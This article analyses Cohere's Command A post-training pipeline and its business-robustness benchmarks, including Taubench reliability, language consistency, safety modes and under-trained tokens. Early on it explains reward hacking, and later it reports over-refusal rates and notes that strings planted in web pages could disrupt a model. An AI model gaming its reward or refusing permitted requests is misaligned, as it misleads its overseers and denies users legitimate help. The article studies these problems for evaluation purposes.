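Polishing starts with "best-of-four" SFT. The model writes four answers to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and Cohere trains on the winner.

Cohere next runs offline preference training with SRPO. It uses the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as W and the lowest-scoring as L, and adds pairs whose results it can check, as in mathematics and code. It also averages log-probabilities over the length of an answer so that long answers don't count for more just because they have more words.

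In the online step, the model writes two new answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and CoPG updates the model. Cohere then alternates between offline and online training until human preference scores stop rising.

Alternating between offline and online training is partly a defence against reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes without giving better answers. Online training is especially prone to this because the model can keep producing whatever scores well. Offline training probably counters this by using a fixed set of answers, some with checked results. Cohere found that when one phase made the model worse, the next was likely to correct the problem.

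The defence is incomplete because the same reward model ranks the SFT answers, chooses most of the preference pairs and scores the online answers. Cohere also removes checked pairs when the reward model gives the correct answer a lower score than the wrong one. This may catch faulty tests, but it also discards the examples that would best counteract the reward model's errors.

To measure the overall effect, Cohere had trained annotators compare Command A with GPT-4o before and after polishing. They didn't know which model had written which answer. A tie counts as half a win:

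| Prompts | Win rate before polishing | Win rate after polishing |
|---|---|---|
| General (350) | 43.2% | 50.4% |
| Reasoning (150) | 41.4% | 51.4% |
| Code (300) | 30.0% | 46.8% |

The gain on code is too large to be chance, but the gains on general and reasoning prompts are less certain. If each prompt received one judgment, chance alone could shift the difference by up to 7 points on the general prompts and 11 on the reasoning ones, which is about the size of the gains.

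Cohere doesn't break these human ratings down by step, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from SFT, SRPO or CoPG, or whether alternating between methods worked better than using one for longer. The ratings also don't separate better content from better presentation. The code prompts mostly asked for analysis and debugging, where clear explanations matter a lot, and Cohere found that annotators especially liked how well Command A followed requests about format and style. Some of the 17-point gain on code may therefore come from clearer answers rather than more accurate ones.

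## Testing robustness and reliability for business use

Human raters judge one answer at a time, but a business needs a model that answers well thousands of times. The model has to succeed on repeated attempts at a task, follow the company's preamble, reply in the right language, refuse only what it should, and handle unusual input. These are separate kinds of robustness, and Command A was better at some than at others.

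According to the biography for his Cambridge talk *10 Slides on Human Feedback*, Bartolo wrote his doctorate on the adversarial robustness of language models and was "leading the post-training team (Command)" at Cohere. This description connects him more closely with post-training than the London biography does.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

Cohere measured consistency with Taubench, a simulated customer-service desk. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) gave a model a company's written policies and a set of tools, and had another language model play the customer. They compared the company's database at the end of each conversation with the correct final state, so an agent that cancelled the wrong order would fail even if it was polite.

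The retail half has 115 tasks, such as cancellations, exchanges and address changes, according to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents that use tools. The retail database holds 500 users and 1,000 orders, and seven of the 15 tools can change records. The other half simulates an airline.

Yao and colleagues also proposed a measure of reliability, the chance that a model solves the same task on every one of k runs. If it succeeds on c of n recorded runs, the estimate for that task is:

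C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. Cohere used ten runs, so a task with nine successes gets 126/210, or 60 percent, for four runs in a row. A task with six successes gets only 15/210, or 7 percent. (Cohere calls the measure "Pass@k", a label that usually means at least one success in k attempts.)

| Model | Retail, one run | Retail, all four runs | Airline, one run | Airline, all four runs |
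|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 60.0% | 40.4% | 45.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 37.7% | 43.0% | 22.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.2% | 46.2% | 46.0% | 22.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 53.3% | 23.1% | 27.2% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.2% | 5.3% | 35.3% | 31.5% |

If Command A had a 60 percent chance of success on every retail task, it would succeed four times in a row only 13 percent of the time. It scored 40.4 percent, which means its successes are concentrated in certain tasks. For example, it might always solve 35 percent of the tasks, solve another 42 percent of them 60 percent of the time, and never solve the other 23 percent. That mixture would score 60.2 percent on a single run and 40.4 percent when all four runs must succeed, almost exactly what Cohere measured, though other mixtures could also fit.

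This is better for a business than failures spread evenly over all tasks. A shop could run its most common requests many times before launch, give the model those it always handles correctly, and leave the rest to staff. The riskiest tasks are those the model gets right only some of the time, because they often pass a single trial and then go wrong for two customers in five. The kind of failure also matters. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists wrong information, broken policies, unfinished transactions and misunderstood requests as typical failures in customer service. An unfinished refund may only require a second call, whereas one that breaks the rules loses the business money.

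Llama 3.3 had the best four-run score on Taubench's airline tasks despite a lower one-run score than Command A, so a model with a higher average score isn't always more dependable. Cohere notes that Taubench results vary a lot between runs, so small gaps mean little.

Cohere trained Command A on complete examples of tool use. Each example contained a request, the available tools, written reasoning about which to use, the tool calls and their results, and a final reply with citations. Better training of this kind should help the model succeed more often, but the *Command A* paper describes no training step that specifically rewards a model for solving the same task every time.

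### Following preambles

Customers will write preambles the model has never seen, so Cohere generated preambles by machine, made them as varied as it could, and attached them to the synthetic prompts in its rating and rewriting loop. Both the example answers and the preference labels took the preamble into account, so a good answer that ignored it should have ranked below one that followed it.

The closest public test is IFEval, which uses 25 kinds of instruction that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. Command A scored 90.9 percent, compared with 92.1 for Llama 3.3 70B and 83.8 for GPT-4o. IFEval uses single prompts, so it doesn't test whether a model still follows a preamble late in a long conversation.

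Cohere's own business benchmark has 22 tasks, including summarizing meetings, extracting information and writing FAQs. Programs check requirements such as word count, and a panel of language models judges qualities such as tone. Command A had a pass rate of 94.2 percent, compared with 87.4 percent for the refreshed Command R+ and 84.2 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cohere designed the test around the work it sells its models for, so the improvement over its older model is more convincing than the lead over Claude.

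### Replying in the right language

Command A was worse than the refreshed Command R+ at replying in the requested language. In the Language Confusion Benchmark, a model receives a request in English with an instruction to reply in another language. An answer passes only if every line is in that language. Command A passed 93.0 percent of the time, against 95.5 percent for the refreshed Command R+, so the failure rate rose by more than half. The older model scored higher in 13 of the 14 languages. The largest drop was in Vietnamese, from 98.3 to 92.2 percent.

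Command A still beat GPT-4o, at 88.9 percent, and Cohere doesn't explain the decline. One possible cause is too much preference training, which Shi and colleagues found could make a model switch languages mid-answer, but no evidence links that problem to Command A. Arabic was the exception, with Command A improving from 94.8 to 98.2 percent. It also became much better at replying in the requested Arabic dialect, scoring 33.5 on prompts in another language, compared with 6.1 for the older model.

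A model can reply in the right language and still do the job less well. On Cohere's translated version of Taubench, Command A's retail score, from a single run, fell from 60.0 percent in English to 36.5 in French, 28.5 in Arabic, 24.4 in Japanese and 22.0 in Korean. GPT-4o's score fell almost as far, to 26.7 percent in Korean, so the problem wasn't peculiar to Cohere. The airline results were less clear. Command A did better in French than in English, but Cohere used only three runs. A company that tests its agent only in English could badly overestimate how well it will serve Korean customers.

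### Refusing the right requests

Cohere's safety rules cover five subjects: violence and hate, misinformation, self-harm, child sexual exploitation, and sexual content. By default, Command A should give factual information about them but not encourage or enable harm. Business customers can choose between two safety modes through the preamble. Contextual mode is much like the default but allows sexual content. Strict mode rules out all five subjects, along with profanity.

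A model trained mostly on examples of refusal may refuse anything that sounds dangerous. Cohere therefore added factual questions about sensitive subjects and innocent requests that resemble harmful ones. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program would be an example of the latter. Cohere also varied the style and wording of its safety data. For the safety expert, SFT mainly reinforced safe behaviour, while preference training mainly reinforced helpfulness. Cohere found that preference training was crucial for limiting needless refusals, but that polishing had the largest effect on the overall balance.

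To test each mode, Cohere used one set of prompts that the model should answer and another that it should refuse. The accuracy score is the average of the share it answered in the first set and the share it refused in the second. In contextual mode, Command A refused 8.3 percent of the prompts it should have answered and had an accuracy of 75.4 percent, which implies that it refused only about 59 percent of the prompts it should have refused. In strict mode, it refused 10.2 percent of the prompts it should have answered and had an accuracy of 87.5 percent, which implies that it refused about 85 percent of those it should have refused. By the same calculation, the refreshed Command R+ correctly refused about a third of such prompts in contextual mode and about half in strict mode. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate than Command A in both modes, though Cohere doesn't treat it as a relevant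 competitor in contextual mode.

Without a preamble, Command A had an overall safety score of 70.4 percent on prompts chosen to provoke unsafe answers. The refreshed Command R+ scored 30.2, GPT-4o 65.6 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 80.0. Cohere defines this score as the plain average of the five areas, but Command A's five published results average 73.9. The other large models' totals are also lower than the averages of their separate results. Cohere doesn't explain the difference, which doesn't affect the ranking.

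Command A won most head-to-head safety comparisons against Claude. When both answers were safe, the judges picked the more useful one, so the comparisons measure usefulness as well as safety. Claude often gave a vague refusal.

The results on needless refusals were mixed. On XSTest, a public set of harmless prompts that sound unsafe, the rate fell from 4.8 percent for the refreshed Command R+ to 1.1 percent for Command A. On Cohere's harder internal test, it rose from 5.3 to 7.1 percent. The published percentages are all consistent with a test of 170 prompts, which would mean 9 refusals for Command R+ and 12 for Command A. That difference is too small to show that Command A is worse on this test, but it gives no sign of improvement either.

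Cohere counts fairness as a form of robustness too. It had models summarize how well applicants' CVs suited a job, then changed details indicating race or gender and looked for meaningful differences in the summaries. Command A showed none for gender and failed about 1 percent of the tests for race. Cohere points out that fairness in hiring software depends more on which CVs the system retrieves than on how it summarizes them.

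### Answering from company documents

A model that answers from company documents also has to recognize when they don't contain the answer. Cohere tested this with questions about technical manuals and workplace policies. Command A treated 96 percent of answerable questions as answerable, up from 78 percent for the refreshed Command R+. On unanswerable questions, accuracy fell from 95 to 91 percent.

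Suppose employees ask 1,000 questions, and 900 of them can be answered from the documents. At these rates, the older model would decline to answer 198 of the answerable questions and try to answer 5 of the unanswerable ones. Command A would decline 36 and try to answer 9. Most companies would prefer Command A, but one made-up answer, about parental leave for example, can do more harm than several unnecessary refusals.

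Command A also handled long documents better than the refreshed Command R+. On RULER, a set of retrieval and reasoning tasks, Command A's score fell from 97.2 percent with 4,000 tokens of input to 90.0 percent with 128,000, while the refreshed Command R+ fell from 96.0 to 64.6 percent.

### Barely trained tokens

Some short inputs can make a model produce nonsense because of how its tokenizer splits text into tokens. The tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, which developers usually build from a smaller collection of text than the one they use for pre-training. If a string is common in the first collection but almost absent from the second, it gets a token that the model has hardly been trained on. A well-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

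Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find under-trained tokens automatically. A model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and training pushes the output vectors of unused tokens in a similar direction. For models such as Command R, which use the same vectors for input and output, Land and Bartolo averaged the vectors of some tokens known to be unused. They then ranked the rest of the vocabulary by the angle between each token's vector and this average.

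They took the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens and prompted the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as confirmed if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1 percent. To check how many tokens this missed by testing only the top 2 percent, they tested all 49,575 eligible tokens of OLMo, an open model. The full test confirmed 191 tokens, compared with 175 from the top 2 percent alone.

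Command R had 306 confirmed tokens out of 5,012 tested, and the larger Command R+ had 75, or about 0.12 and 0.03 percent of their 255,029-token vocabulary. Google's Gemma 7B, with a vocabulary of similar size, had 800. Land and Bartolo also found more than 1,400 emoji tokens in the Command models that ordinary text could never produce. These waste space in the vocabulary but shouldn't cause strange answers, because the tokenizer turns a typed emoji into other tokens.

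The risk to a business is greatest when a model reads web pages or files that its owner doesn't control, since someone could plant such a string on purpose. Reducing the risk takes fairly little effort. Land and Bartolo recommend checking the tokenizer before training and looking for barely trained tokens after small test runs, and a company can also filter those tokens out of its inputs. But this is a narrow kind of robustness, and the study didn't test spelling mistakes, reworded questions or hostile instructions hidden in a document, which are probably much more common.

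### Which documents influence reasoning

A model that has only memorized worked answers is likely to fail when the numbers change. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024), on which Bartolo was the last author, examined whether Command R models rely on memorized answers in this way. The researchers gave 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones to each of two versions, with 7 and 35 billion parameters.

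The researchers wanted to know how much each of 5 million pre-training documents had affected the answers. Measuring this directly would mean removing each document in turn, retraining the model and seeing how the probability of its answer changed, which would take far too much computation. They instead used influence functions, which estimate that change from how the document and the answer would each shift the model's parameters.

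For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55 percent of cases for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4 percent and zero, even though answers to many of the individual steps were elsewhere in the sample. The documents that most influenced the mathematical answers more often explained a method. Documents with the formula for the slope of a line, or code to calculate it, ranked in the top 100 for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger.

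A document that influenced a model's answer to one slope question also tended to influence its answers to the others, even though the numbers differed. This pattern was mostly absent for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. This is good evidence that the models had learned a reusable procedure.

Ruis and colleagues' findings are weaker evidence of robustness. The researchers chose only kinds of problem that a model already solved at least 80 percent of the time, and the larger model reached that level on linear equations only when they restricted the problems to positive solutions. A model that had fully mastered the procedure wouldn't need that restriction. The sample of 2.5 billion tokens was a small part of the pre-training data, so it may have missed influential documents. The study also didn't measure the influence of fine-tuning. The researchers explicitly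 don't claim that such reasoning is never brittle.

Bartolo discussed related subjects in his podcast interview. Metacast's outline of the interview lists model consistency first, then seven minutes on influence functions. For adversarial examples, it cites a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues on how such examples arise. The chapter on business applications and future challenges begins in about the last minute. The outline doesn't include Bartolo's opinions on these topics.

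Quantization, also discussed in the interview, affects reliability because a customer may run a more compressed model than the developer tested. Cohere had a related problem when training Command A. Using 8-bit numbers throughout pre-training slightly lowered the model's results, and some further training with 16-bit numbers restored them.

### What Cohere reports for Command A+

The scores for Command A date from early 2025. Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) reports a score of 85 percent on the telecom part of τ²-Bench, a successor to Taubench, compared with 37 percent for Command A Reasoning. Command A+ supports 48 languages, up from 23, and Cohere's documentation still lists safety modes among its features.

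The telecom result can't be compared directly with Command A's 60.0 percent in retail, and Cohere gives no score for success on every run. If 85 percent is the average for a single run, the rate of four successes in a row could range from 52 percent, if the model is equally likely to fail every task, to 85 percent, if it always solves the same tasks. Cohere repeated some of its other tests, including ten attempts at each question from a mathematics competition, but reported the average.

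Command A+ comes in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions, and Cohere calls the differences in quality "imperceptible". Cohere's announcement compares the speed of different versions but not their benchmark scores. It also has no figures for needless refusals or language consistency, so it doesn't show whether Command A+ has caught up with the refreshed Command R+ at replying in the right language.
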